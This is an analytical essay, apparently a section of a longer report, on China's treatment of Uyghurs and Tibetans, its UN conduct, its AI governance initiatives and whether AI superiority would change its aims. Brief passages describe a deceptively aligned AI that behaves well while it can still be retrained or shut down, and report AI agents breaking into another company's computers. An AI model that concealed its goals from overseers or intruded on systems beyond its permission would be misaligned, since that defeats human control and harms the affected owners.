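China says births fell because people moved to towns and lives became more modern, and points out that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. But most of that decade came before the fall, and urbanisation rarely halves a birth rate in two years. The legal limit for Uyghurs stayed at two children in towns and three in the countryside, but in 2017 Xinjiang tripled the fine for exceeding it, and some local rules threatened offenders with the camps. In 2018 Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. OHCHR concluded that coercion had probably contributed to the fall, though it had only a few first-hand accounts.

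Labour transfers move people from villages into factories and other jobs, in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China. The government presents them as a way to reduce poverty, and many workers probably wanted the wages. But one county deducted points from villagers who were reluctant to train or had "old-fashioned and stubborn ideas". Refusing an official's offer of work was risky with the camps nearby. OHCHR found signs of coercion but could not estimate how many people it affected.

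### Crimes against humanity, or genocide?

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) concluded in August 2022 that China had committed "serious human rights violations" in Xinjiang and that its detention of Uyghurs and others there "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China's UN mission replied that the assessment relied on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. The UN Human Rights Council narrowly voted against debating the assessment.

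The American government has called China's conduct genocide since January 2021, but OHCHR did not. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Measures intended to prevent births within the group can count, even without killing. An unofficial tribunal of lawyers and academics in London found in December 2021 that China had committed genocide through birth prevention alone, and said it had no evidence of mass killing. Human Rights Watch, also in 2021, accused China of crimes against humanity but said it had not documented the intent needed for genocide.

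Beijing may have wanted fewer Uyghur births to make the region easier to control, without wanting to destroy the Uyghurs as a group. The published evidence doesn't settle whether it intended to destroy them, and no international court is likely to rule on the question, because China rejects the jurisdiction of those that could. The detention and birth figures matter more for predicting China's conduct than whether its policies legally count as genocide.

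### Since 2019

A Xinjiang official announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". OHCHR could not check this, but foreign journalists have since found some camps closed or converted and fewer street checkpoints. Beijing replaced Chen as party secretary in 2021, and the regional government now promotes Xinjiang heavily to tourists.

Many of the people sentenced in 2017 are still in prison, since a ten-year sentence from that year runs until 2027. The authorities detained Ekpar Asat, a Uyghur entrepreneur, after he returned from an American exchange programme in 2016, and he was later sentenced to 15 years, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights* (2026). Official reports suggest that labour transfers have continued at around three million a year. The regulations behind the camps also remain in force, so the authorities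 could reopen them without passing a new law.

### Schools and monasteries in Tibet

The Chinese state has intervened heavily in Tibetan schools and religion, though Tibet has had no mass detention on the scale of Xinjiang's. In 2023 three independent UN experts warned that about a million Tibetan children were in state boarding schools. In 2021 campaigners had used official statistics to estimate that at least 78 per cent of Tibetan pupils aged 6 to 18 boarded, compared with a little over 20 per cent of pupils nationally.

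China says that boarding is voluntary and suits a region where families live far apart. This is partly fair, since the 1984 law also recommended boarding schools for remote pastures and mountains. But the authorities have closed many village schools, leaving parents little choice, and most teaching is now in Mandarin. Nobody outside the government knows how many families would choose boarding if they had a good school nearby.

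People who object risk prison. Tashi Wangchuk, a shopkeeper who campaigned for more teaching in Tibetan, received a five-year sentence, according to INDIA New England News' *China’s New ‘Ethnic Unity’ Law Sparks Fears of Tighter Curbs*, though he had asked only for the kind of education the autonomy law describes.

China has stationed officials in Tibetan monasteries since about 2011, and monks must attend political classes and denounce the Dalai Lama. More than 150 Tibetans have set themselves on fire since 2009, many of them calling for his return. In 2016 and 2017 the authorities demolished much of Larung Gar, a huge Buddhist academy in Sichuan, and expelled thousands of monks and nuns, saying the academy was overcrowded and a fire risk.

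Beijing also claims the right to approve the next Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists believe that senior lamas are reborn and that other lamas can recognise the child. In 1995 the Dalai Lama named a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, the second most prominent figure in his tradition. Chinese authorities took the boy away, and he has not appeared in public since. Beijing installed another boy in his place. Since 2007, Chinese regulations have required government approval for all such reincarnations.

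In July 2025, just before he turned 90, the Dalai Lama said that only his office could recognise his successor. He has also said that his successor will be born outside China. There will probably be two rival Dalai Lamas. His tradition also has followers in India, Mongolia and Nepal, so their governments may have to decide which one to receive. China has already punished Mongolia economically for hosting the present one.

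### The turn to assimilation

The 1984 law was a reaction to the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when Mao's supporters attacked minority religions and customs. The law warned officials against Han chauvinism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* dates the change in policy to a 2014 party conference on ethnic policy. Officials have since put a common Chinese identity ahead of minority differences.

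The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect on 1 July 2026, extends this policy to the whole country. It makes Mandarin the main language of teaching from before primary school, as was already the case in Tibet, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia (Manila Bulletin, *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation*, 2026). It also requires parents to teach their children to "love the Chinese Communist Party" (McCarthy, *China tells its ethnic minorities to integrate or face consequences*, 2026). The law does not warn against Han chauvinism.

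In *New Law Engineers Unity*, James Leibold thinks the most revealing feature of China's new law on national unity is how many institutions it involves. Museums, websites and security agencies must all promote a single national identity, local governments must budget for it, and officials' careers depend partly on how well they promote it. Leibold argues that a government confident of national unity would not need such a law.

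Chinese officials say the law will help minorities prosper. Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026) points out that the law also prohibits discrimination against any ethnic group. Fluent Mandarin helps people find work, and many democracies have promoted one national language, sometimes harshly. But in China, families who want their children to learn in Tibetan or Uyghur can't vote for a party that supports them, and they can go to prison for campaigning.

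The law also applies to people outside mainland China who "undermine" ethnic unity. A senior Chinese judicial official called this clause legitimate and necessary, according to The Straits Times' *China ethnic unity law comes into force despite overseas criticism*. The clause resembles Article 38 of Hong Kong's National Security Law. A foreign scholar who has written about Xinjiang might now hesitate to visit China.

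### Would China treat foreigners this way?

People who fear Chinese dominance often cite Xinjiang as an example of how the CCP treats those it fully controls. Others reply that Beijing considers Xinjiang and Tibet its own territory and fears losing them. They argue that it has no such fear about Thailand or Brazil, so it would have no reason to rule their people the same way.

The treatment of other minorities partly supports this reply. The Zhuang, China's largest minority, number nearly 20 million and have no strong separatist movement, and Beijing has never detained them en masse. It has not detained the Hui en masse outside Xinjiang either, though they are Muslim like the Uyghurs, but it has closed many of their mosques and removed domes from others. When Mongols boycotted schools in 2020 over the switch to Mandarin, the authorities arrested protesters and purged Mongol officials but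 did not build a network of camps. The CCP's policy in Xinjiang and Tibet has also varied. In the 1980s, when it already controlled both regions, it allowed mosques and monasteries to reopen. So full control makes mass detention possible but does not always lead to it.

The CCP seems to react most harshly to large groups that are loyal to something other than the party, whether or not they want to secede. In 1999 it banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose followers were mostly Han and claimed no territory. It sent many thousands of them to labour camps without trial. The party would probably see a conquered nation as the same kind of group.

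Xinjiang is also evidence against the idea that China would become gentler if nobody could threaten it. By 2017 China was far stronger than it had been in the 1980s, and Uyghur militants held no territory in Xinjiang and had no support from a foreign government. Beijing nevertheless detained perhaps a tenth or more of minority adults in some counties. Growing more powerful clearly did not make the government less fearful, at least of its own subjects.

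China's treatment of Laos suggests that it treats dependent neighbours very differently from the peoples of Xinjiang and Tibet. Laos is heavily in debt to China but still has its own schools, language, Buddhist monasteries and ruling party, and there is no sign that Beijing wants to replace them. China's demands there are closer to those it makes of other governments. In 2023, for example, Lao police arrested Lu Siwei, a Chinese human rights lawyer on his way to join his family in the United States, and Laos sent him back to China.

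Laos is an easy case, though, because its communist government already cooperates and China has never had to rule a hostile population there. Taiwan would be much harder. In 2022 China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said on French television that Taiwan's people would be "re-educated" after unification. He has a reputation for provocative remarks, and Beijing has published no such plan. But the reassuring argument sets Xinjiang apart because Beijing claims it and fears its independence, and both are also true of Taiwan.

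Laos is a better guide than Xinjiang to how China would treat countries it does not claim, as long as Beijing only wants their governments to cooperate. Xinjiang would become relevant if China occupied one of these countries and met resistance. China's record since 1949 gives little reason to expect it to seek such an occupation, and the cost of ruling Xinjiang helps explain why it might not want one.

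### The cost of watching everyone

Xinjiang's police had advanced software but still needed an enormous number of people. According to a leaked speech by a Chinese minister, the region had 7,629 small neighbourhood police stations. The government also says it assigned 1.1 million officials to make regular visits to 1.6 million local people. In early 2018 the officials were staying in families' homes for at least five days every two months. People who experienced these visits told OHCHR that they could not pray or speak their own language while the officials were there.

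That is roughly one official for every 10 to 15 members of Xinjiang's minorities. At the same ratio, a country of 100 million people, roughly Vietnam's population, would need 7 to 10 million officials. Many would have to speak the local language, and all of them would be far from home. No government could easily find so many people, so the Xinjiang system would be very hard to reproduce in a conquered country.

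The party could not always rely on its officials, either. According to internal documents that the New York Times published in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, the party chief of a county in southern Xinjiang, built large camps but later released more than 7,000 detainees without permission. He worried that mass detention would hurt the local economy and his own career. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it also opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over their conduct in the "fight against separatism". The newspaper said the documents came from a member of China's political establishment who wanted the leaders held responsible.

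AI could do much of the work of these visitors. It could listen to household conversations in Uyghur or Vietnamese, question families by phone and compare what parents and children said. It would not get tired or release prisoners because it had doubts, and it would be less likely to leak documents to a newspaper. The 2017 police platform mainly flagged people for officials to investigate, but a more capable system could do most of the investigating itself.

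China would still need people, or perhaps robots, to make arrests and guard prisons. The same minister said his government had sent 2,500 extra police officers to Xinjiang's prisons in 2017 and 2018.

Better software might spare some innocent people by identifying more accurately who was planning violence, but officials in Xinjiang treated beards, prayers and passport applications as warning signs, and a more accurate system would find more of those too. If AI made constant surveillance cheap enough, a government might need fewer camps, because people who knew they were always being monitored would censor themselves. Researchers found many of Xinjiang's camps in satellite images, but such images would not reveal a system that worked through phones.

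## What world order does China say it wants, and how does it act in the UN?

China's leaders say they want a world order in which large and small countries deal with each other as equals. They also say that China will never seek hegemony, meaning the domination of other states. Some Chinese thinkers go further and argue that China's own past offers a better model of world order than anything the West has produced.

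### All under heaven

The model is *tianxia*, which means "all under heaven". Chinese emperors used the word for the whole civilised world, over which they claimed moral authority. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, revived it in his 2005 book *The Tianxia System*. He argues that Western political thought starts from the individual or the nation-state and treats the world as a leftover space where states compete. He sees even the United Nations as mostly a place where states bargain for themselves. A tianxia system would treat the whole world as its political unit and judge policies by their effect on everyone.

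Zhao's example is the Zhou, a small people who overthrew a larger power about 3,000 years ago. They were too few to control the many other tribes by force, so they needed an arrangement the others would want to join. The Zhou king maintained the common order while the member states ran their own affairs. He had more troops than any one of them, but several together could match him.

Zhao also sets a stricter test of progress than economists usually do. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so one country could take all the gains. Under what Zhao calls a Confucian improvement, each side gains only if the other does. He reasons that states that could only gain together would have little reason to fight.

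Zhao's system has "no outside", so nobody would be a foreigner or a permanent enemy. William Callahan, a political scientist who studies Chinese ideas of world order, finds this more alarming than comforting. In *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), he argues that Zhao would bring back imperial China's hierarchy in a modern form. A country that dislikes such an order cannot leave, and those in charge may treat its refusal to accept the order as a fault to correct. Zhao also thinks leaders can learn what people want by observing them carefully rather than counting their votes, which gives an elite wide discretion.

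Zhao can answer that states would join his system voluntarily and that it would not belong to China. But the king in his example was restrained partly because he was too weak to coerce everyone, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that limit.

### The official version

Zhao does not speak for the government, but Xi sometimes uses similar language. In one New Year address, he said the Chinese have always believed that all under heaven are one family. The official vision is the "community of common destiny", which Beijing now translates as a "community with a shared future". Xi began promoting it in 2013, and China added it to its constitution in 2018. It promises lasting peace, common prosperity and respect for differences, goals that hardly any government would oppose. Four initiatives that Xi has launched since 2021 give a better idea of what would change.

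| Initiative | Launched | Main idea | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Development Initiative | September 2021 | Economic development should come first | Aid and human rights bodies would give less weight to political freedoms |
| Global Security Initiative | April 2022 | No state should make itself safer at another's expense | American alliances, and sanctions without UN approval, would lose legitimacy |
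| Global Civilisation Initiative | March 2023 | Countries should not impose their values on others | Each government could interpret human rights through its own culture |
| Global Governance Initiative | September 2025 | States are equal, and developing ones need more say | Poorer countries would gain influence over finance and over new rules for AI, cyberspace and outer space |

Many governments agree with much of this, and with reason. Developing countries, for example, have a small share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund. But the four initiatives would also weaken alliances, sanctions and criticism of the CCP's human rights record, which are the main tools other states use against the party. They would not require any country to copy China's political system. This fits the view of the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss. As Kuo (2025) summarises it in *Transcript*, an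 episode of his podcast on China, she sees mainly defensive attempts to make the world more accommodating to the party's rule.

China applies these principles unevenly. In the security initiative, it promises to respect every country's territorial integrity and to take every country's "legitimate security concerns" seriously. When Russia invaded Ukraine, two months before Xi announced the initiative, China emphasised Russia's concerns and declined to condemn the invasion. In the governance initiative, it calls on states to apply international law equally, but it still rejects the 2016 award on the South China Sea. It also condemns unilateral sanctions while imposing its own.

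### Was imperial China peaceful?

Chinese leaders often use history to support their promises. Xi said in 2014 that the Chinese nation has no gene for invading others. The best scholarly case for a peaceful past is *East Asia Before the West* (2010), by the American political scientist David Kang. He examines relations between China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam from 1368, when the Ming dynasty began, to 1841, when China was losing a war to Britain. He finds only two wars among the four in nearly five centuries: China's invasion of Vietnam in the early 1400s and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s.

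Kang credits a hierarchy that all four countries understood. Korean and Vietnamese kings sent tribute and acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank. In return, the emperor recognised them as legitimate, let them trade and mostly left them to govern as they liked.

The list could arguably be longer. The Manchus attacked Korea twice in the 1620s and 1630s, shortly before conquering China and ruling it as the Qing dynasty, and a Qing army invaded Vietnam in 1788. A bigger problem is that China did most of its fighting against the peoples to its north and west, as Kang acknowledges. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston, who later compiled the figures on China's militarised disputes, gives an average of 1.12 external wars a year under the Ming, many of them small.

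Yuan-kang Wang, another political scientist, thinks Confucian ideas had little influence on when the empire fought. His *Harmony and War* (2011) finds that the Ming and an earlier dynasty, the Song, tended to attack when they were strong and to defend themselves or buy peace when they were weak. The Ming emperor Yongle led five campaigns into Mongolia. He also sent an army into Vietnam, supposedly to restore its rightful royal family, and then annexed the country. The Vietnamese took two decades to drive the Chinese out. After the Mongols captured a later emperor in 1449, the Ming relied much more on walls.

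In *Interpreting China's Grand Strategy* (RAND, 2000), Michael Swaine and Ashley Tellis reviewed the wars of each major dynasty and found that dynasties used force most in their early, vigorous years, usually to regain border regions that an earlier dynasty had held. Dynasties seldom tried to conquer land far beyond those regions, and as they weakened they turned to trade, gifts and diplomacy. These findings support Wang on when China fought and partly support Kang on how far it wanted to expand.

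Kang and Wang are also describing different neighbours of China. A kingdom with its own officials and Confucian schools could usually keep its independence by accepting a lower rank, although this protection could fail, as it did for Vietnam. Nomadic peoples were much less likely to accept Chinese terms. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people in what is now northern Xinjiang. Most of the population of perhaps 600,000 were killed, died of smallpox or fled.

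The empire is weak evidence about a modern communist state, especially since the Qing rulers were not Han Chinese. But its wars contradict the claim that China has an unusually peaceful tradition. They also make Callahan's worry more concrete, because the peoples who lived peacefully beside the empire were mostly those who accepted its hierarchy.

### Can China's words show its aims?

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examines what Chinese leaders say today, drawing on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Its main sources were the People's Daily, the party's policy magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. The researchers used software to trace the use over time of "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". American writers often quote the first two phrases as signs of hostile ambition.

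Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power that worries more about keeping the regime stable than about expanding. They call its aims "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". Almost every major issue the PRC cares about goes back at least to the Qing, and its claims have been settled or stayed the same while its power has grown quickly. They found little talk of leading the world, and they say the party does not present its form of socialism as a model for other countries. They therefore consider a hostile American military posture in the Pacific unwise.

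China's territorial record is mostly consistent with this, except for its new claim against Bhutan in 2020. But they also say the rest of the region has agreed that Taiwan is Chinese, which is too simple. Japan, for example, has said only that it "understands and respects" Beijing's position.

In summer 2026, *International Security* published four letters about the article and a reply by its authors. In *Correspondence*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) points out that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his co-authors had admitted that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that these words "are what China wants its own people to believe". Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not believe what it teaches its people.

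The other letters came from Rush Doshi, from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, and jointly from Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall. Ghiselli and Hall warn that counting how often a term appears can miss crucial evidence, according to the research project ChinaMed's summary of Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*. A search for the United States by name misses much of Beijing's hostility, because Beijing usually attacks it through euphemisms whose target is clear, such as "certain countries" or "hegemonism."

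According to another passage in the exchange, Beijing's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen" as it has become stronger, even if its goals have not changed. This point does not depend on language, and China's conduct in the South China Sea supports it. Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, had also studied party texts for his book *The Long Game* (2021), and concluded that China was trying to displace the United States as world leader. Because two careful readings of the party's writing reached such different conclusions, there is reason not to rely heavily on either.

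Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending Kang and his co-authors, reasonably objects that their critics treat Beijing's threats as sincere and its peaceful statements as lies without explaining why. It also argues that a government which teaches its people to expect peace will suffer politically if it later does the opposite. That seems less convincing in a country where the party controls the news. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys. China later put missiles there, with no obvious political damage to him at home.

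As a reader commented under the article, rising powers seldom announce that they want to dominate others. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western rule. If China would make the same speeches whether its aims were modest or enormous, we cannot infer its aims from those speeches, and better counting would not solve that problem.

Beijing also has a reason to reassure others whatever its intentions. *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping* (Goldstein, 2020) lists repeated reassurance as one of the three main elements of Beijing's strategy, along with reforming the international order and resisting challenges to its core interests. Chinese scholars can be more candid than officials. Da Wei of Tsinghua University said in a 2025 interview quoted by Kuo that China had neither a strong appetite to replace American leadership nor the capability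 to do so. AI superiority would directly change only the capability.

### Votes and activists at the Human Rights Council

UN votes are a better guide than speeches because they have consequences. On 6 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council considered a proposal by the United States, Britain and others to hold a debate on Xinjiang, where the UN's own human rights office had just reported possible crimes against humanity. The proposal did not ask the council to condemn China or open an investigation, but the council still rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

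Several mostly Muslim countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, voted with China against the debate. Somalia voted for it. So did Honduras, Paraguay and the Marshall Islands, which recognised Taiwan at the time and had no official relations with Beijing to lose. Some of the governments that voted with China probably feared for their loans and trade. Others oppose almost any resolution about a particular country because a later one could be about them. The vote does not show how many were in each group.

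China has also tried to change what the council does. Its first resolution there, on how development contributes to human rights, passed by 30 votes to 13 in June 2017. In March 2018 it proposed "mutually beneficial cooperation" on human rights, which meant relying more on dialogue and technical help and less on naming governments that commit abuses. Only the United States voted against it, while 17 members abstained. A similar Chinese text in June 2020 still passed with 23 votes, but 16 members opposed it. China had the most success in the council, as it did with technical standards, before rich democracies were paying attention.

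China treats activists who go to the UN much more harshly. In September 2013 police detained Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for a human rights course in Geneva. She had been campaigning for citizens to have a say in China's report to the UN Human Rights Council. She fell seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014. Her supporters say the authorities denied her proper treatment. When campaigners tried to hold a minute's silence for her in the council, China blocked it. In 2017 UN security guards removed Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur leader, from a meeting in New York. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who was then a senior UN official, later said on Chinese television that he had ordered the removal.

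China also fills some of the UN places meant for independent groups. *China Targets* examined 106 organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan that have the right to attend UN meetings, and found that 59 had close links to the Chinese government or the CCP. Some of their members praised China's record during debates, and activists complained that others had photographed or followed them.

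Other powers undermine these bodies too. The United States left the UN Human Rights Council in 2018 and again in 2025, and it has imposed sanctions on a UN expert who criticised Israel. But it has mostly used such measures to protect itself and an ally from scrutiny, whereas China also punishes its own citizens for talking to the UN. China's approach requires other countries' diplomats to stay silent about how it governs, but it doesn't require China to tell those countries how to govern themselves. On Xinjiang, 19 votes were enough to block a debate in the council.

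### Vetoes over Taiwan and Syria

As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, China can veto any of the Council's substantive decisions. It rarely used its veto at first. By the end of 2024 it had cast about 20 vetoes since taking its seat in 1971, compared with more than 80 by the United States and well over 100 by the Soviet Union and Russia since 1945.

Two of China's vetoes were about Taiwan, although the resolutions did not mention it. In January 1997 China blocked UN military observers for Guatemala, which was ending a 36-year civil war. Guatemala had diplomatic relations with Taiwan and had invited Taiwanese officials to the signing of its peace agreement. China let the mission go ahead ten days later, after talks with Guatemala. In February 1999 China used its veto to end a UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia, a month after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. China said the force was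 no longer needed, but weeks later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over the war in Kosovo, which borders Macedonia.

Since 2007 China has cast all its vetoes in the UN Security Council together with Russia. Half of its vetoes up to 2024 were about Syria, where it opposed sanctions and other pressure on the government of Bashar al-Assad during the civil war. In 2011 it had abstained when the council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and Western aircraft then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Beijing did not want that to happen again. It had few interests in Syria, so these votes suggest that it cares about the principle that outsiders should not remove governments, though the principle also protects the CCP.

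China also pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, second only to the United States, and usually has more soldiers in peacekeeping missions than any other permanent member of the Security Council. It would rather work through the UN than replace it, perhaps because the UN already gives it a veto and treats most governments as equals, elected or not.

### Building a world AI organisation

China has taken the same approach to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan on global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. The plan includes sharing computing infrastructure and open-source software, agreeing technical standards, testing for safety and helping poorer countries build their own AI. At the same conference China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that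 officials called the organisation a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel", and said that members could develop AI to suit their own circumstances.

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Caixin Global (2026), it is outside the UN system, though UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by Xi, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

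The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None belonged to the G7 or the European Union. Democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa signed alongside Russia, Belarus and Cuba. But of the 11 founders that were on the UN Human Rights Council in October 2022, nine had voted against holding a debate on Xinjiang and two had abstained.

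On 6 November, China ratified the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. By then the organization had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

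Members have practical reasons to join. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China wants the same restrictions lifted. In July Xi had attacked limits on advanced chip exports, saying AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation rather than one country's solo effort. Beijing also presents its cheap open-source models as a public good, and many developing countries could afford little else.

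So far the organisation seems designed more to share technology than to control its members. Joining does not oblige a country to censor its internet or buy from Huawei. But members could become more dependent on Chinese models and data centres, which Beijing could then withhold. Whether the organisation helped members run AI that China could not switch off, and whether it let a country remain a member after receiving a Taiwanese minister, would show Beijing's intentions more clearly.

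### Talking to Washington

Beijing has been willing to discuss the dangers of AI with its main rival. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But two months earlier, China did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a broader set of principles on military AI in Seoul.

After Xi and Trump met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that they would share testing methods too (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

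For a warning channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two sides must then agree which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to do it. One likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into those of the American company Hugging Face in July 2026. Each side would have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival that might exploit them. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, since China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

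Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). He also warned Trump of major setbacks in relations if the United States mishandled Taiwan.

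These talks are mildly encouraging. China has accepted in principle that some uses of AI are too dangerous for either side, and it did so without first asking the United States to give up Taiwan. But neither government has described a way to check that the other keeps a human involved, which would be difficult because the same drone can run with or without human involvement. China also has less to lose from shared limits while it is behind. Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind in chips, and the US government further restricted China's access to them three days before the summit.

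## Does conduct under constraint predict conduct without it?

China may be accepting limits on military AI only because it is behind. The rest of its record may also reflect constraint, because the PRC has always faced at least one state that could do it enormous harm. How well that record predicts China's conduct with AI superiority depends on why China behaved as it did, and there are four main explanations.

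| Explanation | What has shaped China's conduct so far | What China would do with AI superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | It wants little beyond what it already claims | Enforce its existing claims and red lines, then stop |
| Growing aims | It wants about as much as its strength allows | Try to dominate Asia, and perhaps more |
| Concealed aims | It is waiting until nobody can stop it | Pursue goals it has put off or kept quiet about |
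| Insecurity | It pushes hardest when it feels threatened | Relax if it felt safe, push harder if it did not |

Kang, Wong and Chan defend the limited-aims explanation. If they are right, a stronger China would not expand its aims but would achieve its existing ones sooner, which would still be very bad for Taiwan.

### Do aims grow with power?

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that a state's aims grow with its power. In *Better to Be Godzilla than Bambi* (2004), he argues that the most powerful states try to dominate their own region and stop any rival from dominating another. He reasons that no world government protects states from one another, so the safest position is to be much stronger than every neighbour. He expects China to push the United States out of Asia and tell its neighbours how they may behave, but not to try to conquer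 the region as Japan did in the 1930s and 1940s.

This theory needs no evidence about Chinese culture or communism, because it assumes that all states want security. It is hard to test because Mearsheimer says, in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, that he is describing a China far more powerful than the present one. China's caution today therefore does not count against the theory. He did make one prediction we can check. He expected most of China's neighbours, including Russia and Vietnam, to join the United States in containing it, but Russia has moved closer to China.

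Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, replied to him in 2004 that China's leaders seemed to realise that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile. That was a reasonable argument for the next few decades, but it is much less reassuring about a China with AI superiority, because the attempt might then succeed.

In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria argues that a state's aims depend on the power its government can use rather than on the country's wealth. The United States was already rich in the 1880s, but it expanded little abroad until its small federal government grew stronger. If Zakaria is right, AI would enlarge China's aims mainly by making its government more capable. A boom that enriched Chinese companies without strengthening the state would have less effect.

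*What China Will Want* (Legro 2007) argues that power and trade both affect a state through the doctrines its leaders use to justify their actions and their authority. Legro therefore rejects both the forecast that China's ambitions will simply grow with its power and the forecast that trade will make it content. Those doctrines change when events interact with them in certain ways, so China could become more or less ambitious. China's history supports this view. China gave up exporting revolution after 1978 because Mao's policies had left it poor and isolated, even though its power was not falling.

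### Waiting, or feeling threatened

People who think China conceals its aims usually cite the phrase "hide your strength, bide your time". Foreigners generally attribute it to Deng Xiaoping, and Chinese officials prefer to translate it as advice to keep a low profile. *Interpreting China's Grand Strategy* (Swaine and Tellis, 2000) describes a more specific version, a "calculative" strategy. China would concentrate on economic growth, stay on good terms with the major powers, avoid using force and modernise its army. It would leave territorial disputes unresolved until the balance of power had shifted in its favour.

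A country can follow that strategy openly. Deng publicly proposed in 1978 that China and Japan leave the Senkaku/Diaoyu dispute to a later generation, though China clearly still wanted the islands. Swaine and Tellis were unsure whether a stronger China would find it worthwhile to take what it had put off pursuing.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, compares China to a deceptively aligned AI, which has goals its developers would reject but behaves well while they can still retrain it or shut it down. He argues that if a country is collectively smart enough, we can't learn anything about how peaceful it is from its outward behaviour until it passes some threshold of capability.

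The comparison is useful but fits a country less well than a computer program. An AI can hide a goal on its own, but the CCP has about 100 million members, and its leaders have changed several times since Deng. Each new leadership would have to learn the hidden aim, agree with it and keep it from leaking. The party's internal documents on Xinjiang leaked in less than three years. A vague preference for dominance would be easier to hide than a detailed plan.

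The insecurity explanation attributes China's conduct to the CCP's fears. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, argue that Beijing puts the survival of its regime above expansion and regards the United States as the main threat to it. They cite a 2024 Tsinghua University survey in which 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the American goal was to contain China's development, and almost half thought Washington was trying to subvert China's political system. They also say that Beijing generally sees its own actions as reactions to hostile ones.

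Most governments see themselves this way, so the belief does not make the actions defensive. But the explanation can be tested, because if it is right, China should put less pressure on other countries when threats to the party fall. It is hard to decide which threats count, since Scobell and He also say that China's rulers fear the anger of their own people most. AI superiority could end any danger of an American attack without reducing that fear, and a successful democracy in Taiwan or a critical exile in Toronto would still bother the party.

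### Why peaceful conduct proves so little

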